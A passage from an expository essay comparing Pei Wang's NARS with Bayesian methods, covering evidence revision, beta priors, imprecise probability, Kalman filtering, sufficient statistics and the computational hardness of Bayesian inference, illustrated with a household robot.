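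This is surely right, but somebody still has to decide how strongly each experience counts as evidence, and the answer can depend on the agent's other beliefs. *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* gives this dependence as a reason why no fixed set of Bayes factors can be assigned to an experience. For example, the same image of the tiles is weaker evidence if the robot suspects that its lens is smeared. Weisberg argued in 2009 that the input problem has no solution. A Bayesian can add "the lens is smeared" to the proposition space and let the factor depend on it. This works for every source of error that the designer thought of, but an open system also has to handle unforeseen ones.

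### Why frequencies need a second number

Wang's case is much stronger for questions about how often something happens. Suppose one observer has seen ten crows, nine of them black, and another has seen four different crows, three of them black. Together they have seen 12 black crows out of 14, a frequency of 0.857. If the second observer had instead seen 400 crows, 300 of them black (the same proportion), the combined frequency would be 309 out of 410, or 0.754.

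The second observer's frequency is 0.75 in both cases, so no formula that uses only 0.9 and 0.75 can give the correct result in both. Multiplying the odds doesn't help, because 9 to 1 and 3 to 1 give 27 to 1, a probability of 0.964, which is higher than the frequency in either sample. Wang concludes in *Formalization of Evidence* (2009) that a system open to new evidence needs at least two numbers for each belief.

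In NARS these are frequency and confidence. Wang defines both from amounts of evidence, writing w⁺ for the positive evidence and w for all of it:

f = w⁺ / w and c = w / (w + k).

The constant k stands for a fixed amount of evidence still to come. Confidence is the system's current evidence divided by the total it will have after k more units. With k = 1, one crow gives a confidence of 0.5 and 999 crows give 0.999. No amount of observation brings confidence to 1, which Wang reserves for definitions and mathematics. Observations can't revise beliefs with a confidence of 1, so these beliefs are NARS's counterpart to the Bayesian's immovable probabilities.

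The amounts don't have to be literal counts. A confidence of 0.9 means the system holds a belief as firmly as if it had nine ideal observations. NARS counts both shared properties and shared instances as evidence, so a frequency is not always the proportion of some class of things, although it is with the crows.

To revise a belief, NARS adds up the evidence from both sources. Written in terms of frequency and confidence, the rule is:

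f = [f₁c₁(1 − c₂) + f₂c₂(1 − c₁)] / [c₁(1 − c₂) + c₂(1 − c₁)]

c = [c₁(1 − c₂) + c₂(1 − c₁)] / [c₁(1 − c₂) + c₂(1 − c₁) + (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)]

In the crow example, this amounts to adding up the observations. With k = 1, the confidences are 10/11 and 4/5, so c₁(1 − c₂) is 10/55, c₂(1 − c₁) is 4/55, and (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂) is 1/55. The 55s cancel, which leaves a frequency of (10 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.75) / 14, or 12/14, and a confidence of 14/15, or 0.933. One person who had seen all fourteen crows would have arrived at the same frequency and confidence.

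### The same sums in Bayesian form

Anyone who has to bet on the colour of the next crow needs a single number. Wang calls it the *expectation* and obtains it by pulling the frequency towards one-half, more strongly when confidence is low:

e = c(f − 1/2) + 1/2 = (w⁺ + k/2) / (w + k).

For the 14 crows, this is 12.5 / 15, or 0.833.

A Bayesian would put a probability distribution over the unknown proportion θ of crows that are black. The convenient choice is a *beta distribution*, Beta(a, b), whose density at θ is proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1 − θ)^(b−1). Its mean, a / (a + b), is the probability that the next crow is black. Conditionalizing on a black crow adds 1 to a, and conditionalizing on a crow of another colour adds 1 to b.

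A Beta(k/2, k/2) prior becomes Beta(k/2 + w⁺, k/2 + w − w⁺) after the evidence, and its mean, (w⁺ + k/2) / (w + k), equals Wang's expectation. With k = 1, the prior Beta(0.5, 0.5) becomes Beta(9.5, 1.5) after the first ten crows and Beta(12.5, 2.5) after all fourteen, when the mean is again 0.833. Wang's 1993 paper used k = 2, which makes the prior uniform and gives Laplace's rule of succession. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) works through the case of n successes in n trials, where the next trial succeeds with probability (n + 1) / (n + 2).

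The study door example now seems less of a problem for the Bayesian. The robot without evidence can start with Beta(0.5, 0.5), and the robot with records of 1,000 nights can start with Beta(500.5, 500.5). After nine shut nights out of ten, the first robot's probability of a shut door rises from 0.5 to 0.864, and the second's rises only to 0.504. A Bayesian whose proposition space includes statements about the long-run frequency can therefore revise in Wang's sense without keeping the raw data, because the two beta parameters encode how much evidence there was.

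### Wang's rejoinders

In his 2001 paper, Wang notes that the expectation formula resembles the beta result and a formula of Carnap's, but he denies that NARS is an application of probability theory.

One of his reasons is that the Bayesian calculation refers to a "real" probability, the limit that the frequency approaches in the long run, but an open system can't know that any such limit exists. De Finetti had an answer, which Jeffrey endorses. If an agent's probabilities for a series of coin tosses don't depend on the order of heads and tails, the agent can calculate as if the coin had an unknown chance of heads without believing that there is one. With a uniform prior, for example, the agent's degree of belief is 1/2 that one toss will land heads and 1/3 that two in a row will, so after one head its degree of belief in a second is 2/3.

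De Finetti's approach still assumes that order is irrelevant, which can be badly wrong, but NARS makes the same assumption whenever it simply adds up evidence. *Radical Probabilism*, an essay on Jeffrey's philosophy, describes a coin that lands heads 5 times, then tails 25 times, then heads 125 times, and so on, with each run five times as long as the last. The frequency of heads never settles, and doing without a true probability gives NARS no advantage here. After 155 tosses, NARS with k = 1 and an agent with a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior both have an expectation of about 0.84 for heads, and NARS has a confidence of 0.994, just as a run of 625 tails begins.

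Wang also argues that higher-order probabilities lead to a regress. If we describe the uncertainty of a probability with a second probability, that one may be uncertain too and need a third. This is a fair objection to someone who thinks of each probability as an estimate of a real value. A beta distribution can instead represent the agent's opinion without estimating anything, and an agent that wants one number can take the mean. Wang says that confidence avoids the regress because its next value is predictable: after k more units of evidence, c becomes 1 / (2 − c), whatever that evidence is. But a + b in the beta distribution grows just as predictably, from w + k to w + 2k.

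Wang adds that second-order probabilities don't support revision. He is right about a single second-order number, such as a 70% probability that 0.9 is correct, because we can't work out from it how many crows anyone has seen. But a whole beta distribution does support revision. Both methods also require a subjective choice. Wang calls k a "personality parameter" with no best value, and a larger k makes the system more cautious. A Bayesian faces the same choice in picking the prior.

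His best reply is that each belief in NARS has its own body of evidence, so each is like a small distribution. In a personal blog post, *A non-equivalence between Non-Axiomatic Logic and Probability Theory*, digikar99 (2025) similarly contrasts NARS, which can describe beliefs independently of each other, with probability theory, in which a probability belongs to a space of alternatives. The match with the beta distribution holds for one belief at a time.

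NARS can assign incoherent expectations to two related statements. Suppose the robot has records of the study door for 1,000 nights, and it was shut on 500 of them. On four other nights, somebody recorded whether the study and kitchen doors were both shut, and they were on three. With k = 1, NARS expects the study door to be shut at 0.5 and both doors to be shut at 0.7, even though both can't be shut unless the study door is. Wang chose the expectation formula so that the values for a statement and its negation always add up to 1. This prevents one kind of Dutch book, but it doesn't prevent incoherence between two statements with separate evidence.

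A single distribution can't contain such a pair. It has to represent how the doors are related, so new evidence about one door may change the probability of the other and of much else. So although the beta distribution gives a Bayesian a way to weigh old evidence against new, which Wang claims a Bayesian lacks, it doesn't show that an agent can revise every belief with so little computation and also keep them all consistent. That is the harder task for an agent with thousands of related beliefs.

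### Walley's intervals

Wang considers Peter Walley's theory of imprecise probability the probabilistic theory closest to his own. *Uncertainty measures* (Cuzzolin, 2021) explains that, in Walley's theory, an agent may have two prices for the same bet. Its lower probability for an event is the highest price at which it will buy a bet that pays 1 if the event happens, and its upper probability is the lowest price at which it will sell that bet. At prices in between, it does neither. A set of probability distributions, instead of a single one, can also describe such an agent.

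For repeated events, one can use the set of all beta priors in which a + b equals a fixed number s. After m successes in n trials, the lower probability of another success is m / (n + s) and the upper probability is (m + s) / (n + s). NARS has the same interval when k = s. Wang interprets its ends as the lowest and highest frequencies the system could have after k more units of evidence. For the crows, the ends are 12/15 and 13/15, or 0.8 and 0.867. The midpoint is the expectation, 0.833, and the width is 1 minus the confidence.

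A wider interval shows greater ignorance. The robot that knows nothing about the study door has an interval from 0 to 1, and the robot with 1,000 nights of records has one from 0.4995 to 0.5005. Neither Wang nor Walley treats the interval as containing a true chance. Wang says the two theories lead to the same decisions wherever both apply, though they are designed for somewhat different choices. Walley's agent can refuse to trade at a price of 0.82 for a black crow, while Wang intends his expectation for cases where the system must bet one way or the other.

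They differ more in how they treat consistency. Walley extends probability theory, and every distribution in his agent's set covers the whole space and obeys the axioms, whereas no common distribution or set of distributions underlies the beliefs of NARS. Wang's course notes, *Artificial General Intelligence*, list imprecise probability among several approaches that don't fully meet his needs. Sets have another advantage for groups of agents, which Stewart and Ojea Quintana show in *Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning*. If agents pool their opinions as sets, they reach the same result whether they pool before or after conditionalizing, and the same holds for one version of Jeffrey's rule.

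Walley's agent gives up a single consistent distribution and uses a set of distributions instead. Jeffrey thought a Bayesian could accept this, and he represented his own beliefs the same way. This doesn't make the task easier for a robot with limited memory, which must now maintain many distributions.

### Overlapping evidence

Multiplying Bayes factors and adding up crows both give wrong results if two reports share evidence. Suppose the moisture sensor's signal reaches the robot twice, once through its own wiring and once through the house network. If the robot treats the messages as independent, it multiplies 4 by 4 and gets odds of 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94, when the correct probability is 0.8. An agent that counts the same crows twice makes the same mistake.

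When NARS detects that two beliefs share evidence, it keeps the one with the higher confidence instead of combining them. If all four of the second observer's crows were among the first observer's ten, this gives the right answer, a frequency of 0.9 from ten crows. But suppose the observers had only one crow in common, a black one. The correct total is then 11 black crows out of 13, or 0.846. NARS would stay at 0.9 and ignore the three new crows. Wang accepts this kind of loss because he thinks a system with limited resources can't separate the contribution of each piece of evidence.

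A Bayesian can get 11 out of 13 if the proposition space has a separate statement for each crow. The shared crow is then the same statement in both reports, and learning it a second time changes nothing because its probability is already 1. But this requires a record of which crows each observer saw. A Bayesian who has kept only the two beta numbers is no better off than NARS, because reports of 9 out of 10 and 3 out of 4 could have anywhere from zero to four crows in common.

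## When can a system learn from new data without keeping the old?

The household robot has deleted Monday's camera images, but it may not need them. If its current distribution already reflects everything relevant in those images, the robot can start from that distribution on Friday and reach exactly the beliefs it would have reached if it had kept the images. A Bayesian can prove this, but only under assumptions that an open system may not be able to maintain.

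### Yesterday's posterior as today's prior

Let θ stand for whatever the robot wants to know, such as the temperature of the living room, and let x₁, x₂ and so on be its readings. Suppose it has already conditionalized on all the readings before the nth. When the nth arrives, conditionalizing gives

P(θ | x₁, …, xₙ) ∝ P(xₙ | θ, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) × P(θ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The robot multiplies the two terms on the right for every value of θ, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. The last term is the distribution it already has. The term before it is the *likelihood*, the probability of the new reading for a given θ. The robot still needs the old readings to calculate the likelihood.

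The old readings drop out if all the readings are independent given θ, so that each has its own separate error. The formula then becomes

P(θ | x₁, …, xₙ) ∝ P(xₙ | θ) × P(θ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁),

and the robot needs only its current distribution and the new reading. Yesterday's posterior serves as today's prior, and the robot can repeat the step for as long as it runs.

The second assumption is that the model is fixed. The designer must choose in advance which quantities are unknown and how probable each reading is given their values, and never change either choice. Within such a model, learning from one reading at a time is exact.

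Wang himself derived a version of this recursion in 1993. His version doesn't assume independence, but its distribution has to cover every possible reading as well as the unknown quantities, which is the same problem we saw with the hundred readings from the moisture sensor. If independence holds, the robot only has to store a distribution over θ and one formula for the probability of any reading given θ, which it applies to each reading as it comes in.

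Real readings often aren't independent. If a thermometer has an unknown constant offset, a high first reading makes a high second one more probable, even for someone who knows the temperature. The designer can handle this by treating the offset as another unknown quantity. Given both the temperature and the offset, the readings are independent again, so the robot can apply the recursion to both together. This works for every source of dependence the designer has thought of.

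### A room temperature, calculated twice

Suppose the robot's prior for the temperature is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 20 degrees and a variance of 4. The *variance* measures how widely the distribution spreads around its mean. Two thermometers, whose errors are normal with a variance of 1, then read 23 and 21 degrees.

The calculation is simplest in terms of *precision*, which is 1 divided by the variance. When the robot takes in a reading, it adds the reading's precision to the precision of its current estimate. Its new mean is the average of the old mean and the reading, weighted by their precisions. After the first reading, the mean is (0.25 × 20 + 1 × 23) / 1.25, or 22.4. After the second, it is (1.25 × 22.4 + 1 × 21) / 2.25, or 21.78.

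| Stage | Precision | Variance | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.25 | 4 | 20 |
| After the reading of 23 | 1.25 | 0.8 | 22.4 |
| After the reading of 21 | 2.25 | 0.444 | 21.78 |

If the robot waits and processes both readings at once, it gets a mean of (0.25 × 20 + 23 + 21) / 2.25 = 21.78 and a variance of 0.444, the same as before. Taking the readings in the opposite order changes the intermediate mean to 20.8 but not the final result.

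Engineers usually write the same step as a correction. The robot moves its mean towards the reading by a fraction of the gap between them. This fraction, called the gain, is the mean's variance divided by the sum of the mean's variance and the reading's variance. The first gain is 4/5, so the mean rises by 0.8 × 3, from 20 to 22.4. The second is 0.8/1.8, or 0.444, so the mean falls by 0.444 × 1.4, to 21.78. This is the static case of the *Kalman filter*, which engineers use to navigate aircraft, ships and spacecraft.

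In the full filter, the unknown quantity can change between readings. If the temperature drifts at random after the first reading, with a variance of 0.2, the robot adds 0.2 to its own variance, raising it from 0.8 to 1. The gain for the second reading is then 0.5, and the mean becomes 21.7. The robot gives slightly more weight to the newer reading because the older one is out of date. It still stores only two numbers, and its beliefs about the current temperature are still exact, provided that the drift and the errors are normal with the variances in the model and that each drift is independent of earlier ones.

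The mean and variance, like the two beta counts for the crows, meet Wang's requirement of at least two numbers per belief. A robot with a mean of 20 and a variance of 0.01 would move its estimate only to 20.03 after the reading of 23.

### What a sufficient summary contains

After a thousand readings, the robot would need only its prior, the number of readings and their total. The number and total form a *sufficient statistic*, a summary that preserves everything in the data relevant to a model's unknown quantities, θ. Ronald Fisher introduced the concept. *Summary Statistics in Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2015) gives two definitions. In the classical definition, a summary is sufficient if the distribution of the full data, given the summary, doesn't depend on θ, so the remaining details provide no more information about θ. In the Bayesian definition, a summary is sufficient if it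 gives the same posterior as the full data for every prior. The two definitions are equivalent when θ consists of finitely many numbers.

To see why the count and total are sufficient here, multiply the likelihoods of n readings, each with a variance of 1. Apart from a constant, the product is

exp(−½ Σ(xᵢ − θ)²) = exp(θ Σxᵢ − nθ²/2) × exp(−½ Σxᵢ²).

The last factor doesn't contain θ, so it multiplies the probability of every temperature by the same amount and cancels when the robot rescales. The factor before it depends on the readings only through their number, n, and their total, Σxᵢ. The general result, called the factorization theorem, is that a summary is sufficient exactly when the likelihood splits into one factor that involves the data only through the summary and another that doesn't involve θ.

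Every model has a sufficient statistic, because the complete data always count as one. A robot with fixed memory needs one that stays the same size as the data grow.

### The Pitman–Koopman–Darmois theorem

It can if the model belongs to an *exponential family*, a set of distributions whose densities have the form

f(x | θ) = h(x) exp(η(θ) · T(x) − A(θ)).

Here T(x) is a fixed-length list of numbers calculated from one observation, η(θ) is an equally long list of weights, and A(θ) makes the total probability 1. To multiply the likelihoods of n observations, the robot adds up their T values, so it only needs to store those totals and n. For temperature readings with a known variance, T(x) is just x. If the variance is unknown too, T(x) consists of x and x², so the robot must also keep the total of the squares. The distributions for yes/no outcomes and for random counts, such as the number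 of times a doorbell rings in a day, also belong to exponential families.

The Pitman–Koopman–Darmois theorem states that, under certain regularity conditions, only exponential families have a sufficient statistic of fixed size when the observations are independent and come from the same distribution. For other models, *Summary Statistics in Approximate Bayesian Computation* notes, the dimension of any sufficient statistic increases with the sample size. Georges Darmois published a version of the theorem in 1935, and E. J. G. Pitman and Bernard Koopman followed in 1936. *Laws of thermodynamics for exponential families* (2025) calls the result foundational and treats having a sufficient statistic of fixed size as the defining property of exponential families.

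The theorem can fail when its regularity conditions aren't met. One condition is that the range of possible observations must not depend on θ, which *Generalized Fisher-Darmois-Koopman-Pitman Theorem and Rao-Blackwell Type Estimators for Power-Law Distributions* (2022) states as a common support for the whole family. Suppose a message on the house network is equally likely to take any time from zero up to an unknown maximum. The robot can then learn everything relevant from the longest delay so far and the number of messages. It never needs to keep more than these two numbers, although the model isn't an exponential family. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) uses this kind of distribution to show that the statistician Harold Jeffreys (not the Jeffrey of Jeffrey's rule) stated the theorem too broadly in his textbook because he left this condition out.

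The summary must also vary smoothly with the data. Otherwise, the robot could interleave the digits of a thousand readings into one very long decimal and call it a single-number summary. That number would meet the definition of sufficiency but save no memory.

### A thermometer that sometimes glitches

A small, sensible change to the temperature model takes it outside the exponential families. Suppose 95% of readings have the usual variance of 1, but the other 5% are glitches with a variance of 100, and the robot can't tell which are which. The readings now come from a *mixture* of two components, so the likelihood of each reading is a sum of two terms, one for a good reading and one for a glitch.

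When the robot multiplies the likelihoods of two readings, it gets four terms: both good, only the first good, only the second good, and both glitches. After n readings, the exact posterior has up to 2ⁿ terms, each with its own mean, variance and weight. At one reading a minute, the robot could have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ terms after five hours. *Online and Distributed learning of Gaussian mixture models by Bayesian Moment Matching* (2016) describes the same growth for a mixture of M components, which produces Mᴺ terms after N data points. The paper's algorithm replaces the posterior with a simpler one after every observation, so its result is approximate.

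There can be fewer terms than the maximum because some terms coincide. In a mixture of two distributions of counts, two ways of dividing the observations lead to the same term if they put the same number of observations, with the same total, into the first component. *Bayesian Inference on Mixtures of Distributions* (2008) gives an example in which eight observations produce 41 distinct terms instead of 256. *Exact Bayesian Analysis of Mixtures* (2010) includes a sample of ten zeros, for which only the number of zeros in each component matters, so there are 11 terms instead of 1,024.

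Even so, the exact method remains impractical. Both works found that the number of distinct terms still grows very fast, and *Exact Bayesian Analysis of Mixtures* could handle only two components. Temperature readings with several decimal places would also seldom produce equal totals. However, *Exact Bayesian Analysis of Mixtures* reports that a few of the terms usually carry most of the probability, which approximate methods can exploit.

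After five hours, though, the readings are just 300 numbers. In this model the raw data take far less memory than the exact posterior written out term by term, so a robot that must give exact answers should keep its readings and discard the posterior.

The system could also restrict θ to a finite list, say 10,000 possible temperatures. It would store one probability for each temperature and multiply it by the likelihood of every new reading, including glitches, and the list would never grow. This is consistent with the theorem, because any finite set of distributions with a common support fits inside some exponential family. The calculation is exact for the restricted model, but the designer must choose the list in advance. This is easy with one unknown quantity, but with six, a list with 100 values for each would need a trillion entries.

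### Changing the prior afterwards

Suppose the manufacturer based the temperature prior on heated living rooms, then finds out that this room is an unheated conservatory. The prior should have had a mean of 16 and a variance of 1. The robot has already processed the readings of 23 and 21 and deleted them.

It can still correct its beliefs. The posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, so the robot divides out the old prior and multiplies by the new one:

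new posterior ∝ old posterior × new prior / old prior.

In the temperature example, the robot has a precision of 2.25 and a weighted total of 49. Removing the old prior's 0.25 and 5 leaves 2 and 44, the two readings' contribution. Adding the new prior's 1 and 16 gives 3 and 60, so the corrected mean is 20 and the variance is 0.333. The robot would have reached the same result if it had started with the right prior. To make this correction, it needs a copy of the old prior. The old prior also must not have given zero probability to any value that has a nonzero probability under the new one, because the robot can't divide out a zero.

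This weakens part of Wang's case, because background knowledge that arrives late can enter through a corrected prior even if the proposition space has no statement for it. A designer who learns about Tweety a day late can give "Birds can fly" a slightly lower prior and keep everything the system has learned since, provided the system hasn't already counted Tweety among its observations. But the designer has to work out the new prior. A system without a designer's help would need a way to do that, and conditionalizing doesn't provide one.

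### Finding out that a sensor was faulty

Now suppose the prior was right, but the first thermometer turns out to have been faulty and its reading worthless. The robot's distribution should then be the one it would have reached from the prior and the second reading alone, with a mean of (0.25 × 20 + 21) / 1.25, or 20.8, and a variance of 0.8.

If the robot has stored the reading of 23, the correction is easy. It subtracts 23 from the weighted total of 49 and 1 from the precision of 2.25, which leaves 26 / 1.25, or 20.8. But if it has kept only the posterior, it doesn't know what to subtract. Any two readings that add up to 44 would have given it the same mean and variance:

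| Faulty first reading | Second reading | Mean after both | Correct mean without the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 21 | 21.78 | 20.8 |
| 22 | 22 | 21.78 | 21.6 |
| 30 | 14 | 21.78 | 15.2 |

The summary was sufficient for estimating the temperature on the assumption that both thermometers worked, but not for deciding what to believe once that assumption fails. Wang's central step, that nobody can infer the evidence from the distribution alone, holds here even though the proposition space isn't tiny and the belief isn't a single number.

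The robot could also learn that the thermometers work but are much noisier than the manufacturer believed. Readings of 30 and 14 would support this far more strongly than two readings of 22. Both pairs add up to 44, so the robot can't tell them apart from the total alone. It could if it had also kept the total of the squares.

A designer can guard against some of these problems. The robot could keep a separate count and total for each thermometer, then subtract everything that came from a faulty one. This uses little memory, but if the thermometer was faulty only from Tuesday to Thursday, the robot can't remove just those readings unless it also kept separate totals for each day. The designer could instead include the possible fault in the model. The robot would then maintain one posterior that includes the first thermometer's readings, another that leaves them out, and a probability that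 the thermometer works. This only doubles the size of the summary if the thermometer either always works or never does, but if it can fail on any single reading, the model becomes the mixture with up to 2ⁿ terms.

In each case, the designer has to foresee which questions the system will need to answer. For example, the designer may not have considered that sunlight would reach the second thermometer through a skylight for forty minutes every afternoon in June. If the robot discovers this in July, it needs the June readings and their times to correct for it.

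### Which part of the claim about raw data is right?

Wang's Temple University lecture page *NARS as an AGI* says that a system with limited resources can't consider all its past experience when it evaluates a conclusion. This is wrong as a general claim about memory. With a suitable fixed model, a robot can keep a mean that gives each of a million readings its due weight, while storing no more than it did after the first reading. For the same reason, the reconstructed step in Wang's argument, that a system without a general revision rule must rebuild its distribution from the raw data, is too strong.

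A system still needs old data when it revises how those data bear on its questions, and no fixed-size summary can prepare it for every such revision. An open system can't rule these revisions out, since some of its new evidence may concern its own sensors. In his exchange with Michaud, Wang similarly writes that traditional statistics could manage without continuously revising its models, but AI can't. His example is language, where changing usage undermines the assumption that all the data come from one distribution. A Kalman filter can follow a kind of change that its designer built into the model, but it can't replace the model itself.

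A system that needs its old data sometimes has enough memory to keep it. One temperature reading a minute for ten years makes about 5.3 million readings, which take up about 42 megabytes at eight bytes each. The robot's camera, however, takes ten one-megabyte images a second, or 864 gigabytes a day, which is why the robot no longer has Monday's images. Even if the robot had kept everything, it would still need time to process the data again.

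## What does it cost to compute or rebuild the whole distribution?

Suppose the household robot has kept a million temperature readings. With the recursive method, it calculates one likelihood for each reading as it arrives, or a million altogether. With *replay*, which means recomputing its beliefs from the stored raw data, it returns to its prior each time. It then calculates one likelihood after the first reading, two after the second, and so on. If it replays everything after every reading, the total is 1,000,000 × 1,000,001 / 2, or about 5 × 10¹¹. At a million likelihoods a second, the recursive method takes one second in total and replay takes nearly six days. (These figures are for one possible temperature. A robot with a list of 10,000 temperatures must multiply both by 10,000.)

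A sensible robot would use the recursion while its model stays the same and replay the raw data only when the model changes. If the model changed after every thousandth reading, the replays would total about 5 × 10⁸ likelihoods, or just over eight minutes of computing. At one reading a minute, the robot would spread those eight minutes over nearly two years.

The total computation is therefore manageable, but a single replay can still finish too late. Replaying a million readings takes a second, and the robot with the tray of glasses has half a second. It could act on its old distribution while the replay runs in the background, but it has just found that distribution to be wrong. Replaying camera images takes even longer, because calculating the likelihood of an image takes much more work than calculating that of a temperature.

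The robot also has to store its distribution and calculate probabilities from it, even if it never looks at old data.

### Storing the distribution

A full probability table for n yes/no statements needs 2ⁿ − 1 numbers, one for each possible world except the last, whose probability can be calculated from the others because they must all add up to 1. Three hundred statements need about 2 × 10⁹⁰ numbers, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

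Davis (2013) points out in *The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability Theory* that the well-known arguments for probability, such as the Dutch book argument, show that some probabilistic model fits a rational agent's beliefs, but not that the model is small enough to use. Almost all models of k statements have 2ᵏ − 1 independent numbers, while a useful one has a small multiple of k, or at most a small multiple of k².

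The usual way to get a small model is a *Bayesian network*, a diagram with an arrow to each statement from every statement it directly depends on, called its parents. Each statement has a table of its probability for every combination of its parents' truth values. If none of 300 statements has more than three parents, each table has at most eight numbers and the whole network at most 2,400. The tables can be this small because the network assumes that once we know whether a statement's parents are true, we can learn more about it only from statements that depend on it, directly or indirectly.

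The saving disappears when a statement has many parents. In an example from Davis, a company's decision to hire someone depends on a ten-question test. A network with an arrow from each question to the decision needs 1,024 numbers for the decision alone, and Davis estimates that learning them would take about a million examples. Adding a few hidden variables between the questions and the decision reduces the network to 84 numbers. But the company mostly hires people who get at least five questions right, and a program that applies this rule without using probabilities is right 90% of the time. So a distribution can have a short description, but someone has to find it because the table doesn't show it.

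Learning can also destroy the independence that made a network small. Suppose a leak and a spill each have a probability of 0.1, independently, and the tiles are wet exactly when at least one has occurred. After the robot learns that the tiles are wet, the probability of a leak rises to 0.1 / 0.19, or about 0.53. If it then learns that there was a spill, the probability of a leak falls back to 0.1. The two causes are therefore no longer independent once the robot knows the tiles are wet. The robot can leave "the tiles are wet" in the network as an observed statement, but its network then grows with every observation. If it deletes the observation to save memory, it has to link the two causes directly. Over a long period, a robot that uses each posterior as its next prior may end up with links between almost all its variables.

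### Calculating a probability

A robot that can store its network may still be unable to get an answer from it in time. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is *NP-hard*, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in the class NP. NP contains the yes/no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof of "yes". "Quickly" here means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody knows a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe there is none.

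Cooper's proof turns a logic problem into a network. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the letters in a formula satisfies all of its many short clauses, such as "A or not B or C". This problem is NP-complete. In the network, each letter has a probability of 1/2 of being true, each clause has its own statement, and a final statement is true exactly when all the clauses are. A chain of intermediate statements keeps every table small. The final statement has a probability above zero exactly when the formula has a solution, so even deciding whether a probability is zero is NP-hard.

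This result applies to inference in general. *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* specifies that the network can have any structure and that any of its statements can serve as evidence. Shimony (1994), in *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard*, proved that finding the most probable explanation of some evidence is NP-hard even for compact networks, whose size grows only in proportion to the number of variables.

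Approximation is equally hard in the worst case. In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that estimating a conditional probability to within any fixed error below 1/2 is NP-hard. Always answering 0.5 keeps the error to at most 1/2. They also showed that no fast randomised algorithm can achieve an error below 1/2 on more than half of its runs, unless fast randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP.

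An algorithm that gave even such a poor estimate could find a solution to the formula or show that none exists. In Cooper's network, it would treat the final statement as evidence and estimate the probability of the letter A. If the estimate is at least 1/2, the true probability must be above zero, so some solution makes A true. If the estimate is below 1/2, the true probability must be below 1, so some solution makes A false. The algorithm can set A to that value, add it to the evidence, and go on to B. When it has set every letter, it checks the result against the formula. If the check fails, the formula has no solution.

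Dagum and Luby's result depends on the robot having evidence. Without evidence, the robot can simulate its network from causes to effects and count how often the tiles come out wet. With 10,000 simulations, the typical error is at most half a percentage point. But if the robot has thirty independent reports, each of which had an even chance of coming out as it did, only about one simulation in a billion will match them all. Better methods exist, but none is fast on every network unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

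### Treewidth

Exact calculation is fast when a network is close enough to a tree. A common method links any two parents of the same statement, then removes the statements one at a time by adding up over each one's two truth values. Each removal leaves a table covering all the statements that were linked to the removed one, so the method links those to one another. The *treewidth* is the largest number of neighbours that any statement has when the method removes it, using the order that makes this number smallest. It is 1 in a chain, where each statement depends only on the one before.

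With binary variables and a treewidth of w, the largest table in the calculation has 2^(w+1) entries. *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2016) notes that exact inference is tractable if both the treewidth and the number of values per variable are bounded. Finding the best order for eliminating variables is itself NP-hard, according to Bayesian Programming's *Computational complexity of Bayesian inference*, but a reasonably good order is often enough.

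Suppose the robot has a statement "this tile is wet" for each floor tile, and each statement depends on the ones for the tile to the left and the tile above. The treewidth is then the number of tiles along one side of the floor.

| Floor | Numbers in a full table | Numbers in the network | Entries in the largest table during calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 tiles | 3 × 10⁷ | at most 100 | 64 |
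| 20 × 20 tiles | 3 × 10¹²⁰ | at most 1,600 | 2 million |
| 60 × 60 tiles | 5 × 10¹⁰⁸³ | at most 14,400 | 2 × 10¹⁸ |

The robot could store the network for the largest floor in a small fraction of its memory, but it could not calculate exact probabilities from that network with this method.

### Checking whether beliefs are coherent

A Bayesian network is coherent by construction, because its tables define a probability for every possible world. But an agent that collects probabilities from different sources, or revises its beliefs one at a time, has to check whether its probabilities are coherent.

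Suppose the robot gives a probability of 0.7 to each of these statements about tonight: exactly one of the kitchen and study doors is shut, exactly one of the study and hall doors is shut, and exactly one of the kitchen and hall doors is shut. Whichever doors are shut, either none of the statements is true or exactly two are, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 2. Here they add up to 2.1, so the three probabilities are incoherent. Checking them in pairs wouldn't reveal the mistake, because any two of them are coherent.

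Deciding whether the probabilities assigned to a list of sentences fit any distribution is called *probabilistic satisfiability*. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou proved in 1988 that it is NP-complete. It is NP-hard because it includes the problem of deciding whether the sentences can all be true together, which is the case where every probability is 1. It is in NP because k probabilities that fit some distribution also fit one that gives positive probability to at most k + 1 possible worlds, and a computer can check a distribution that small quickly.

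A Bayesian can fairly reply that true-or-false beliefs have the same problem. Checking whether a set of them is consistent is NP-complete, and the problem remains NP-complete when probabilities are added. NARS avoids this computation because Wang doesn't require its beliefs to be consistent, and a probabilistic system could relax the same requirement. The result therefore counts against requiring complete consistency from any bounded agent, whether or not its beliefs are probabilistic.

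Probability does add computation when the agent needs exact numbers. In Cooper's network, the probability of the final statement equals the number of solutions divided by the number of possible assignments, so calculating it means counting every solution. Computer scientists believe that counting them all is much harder than finding one.

### Learning many tasks without forgetting

A related problem arises in *continual learning*, where a system learns a series of tasks one after another. Neural networks that learn this way tend to get worse at earlier tasks, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020) asked what a system would need to avoid it.

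In this setting, the system has a current parameter value, θ, and a store of whatever else it keeps. When data for a new task arrive, it computes a new θ and a new store from the old ones and the new data. A criterion defines which values of θ are good enough for each task, such as those with average error below some limit. An algorithm is *optimal* if, for every permitted sequence of tasks, its θ after each task is good enough for all the tasks so far. It must also treat two tasks alike if exactly the same values of θ are good enough for both. The definition covers Bayesian systems, because θ can be a whole posterior distribution.

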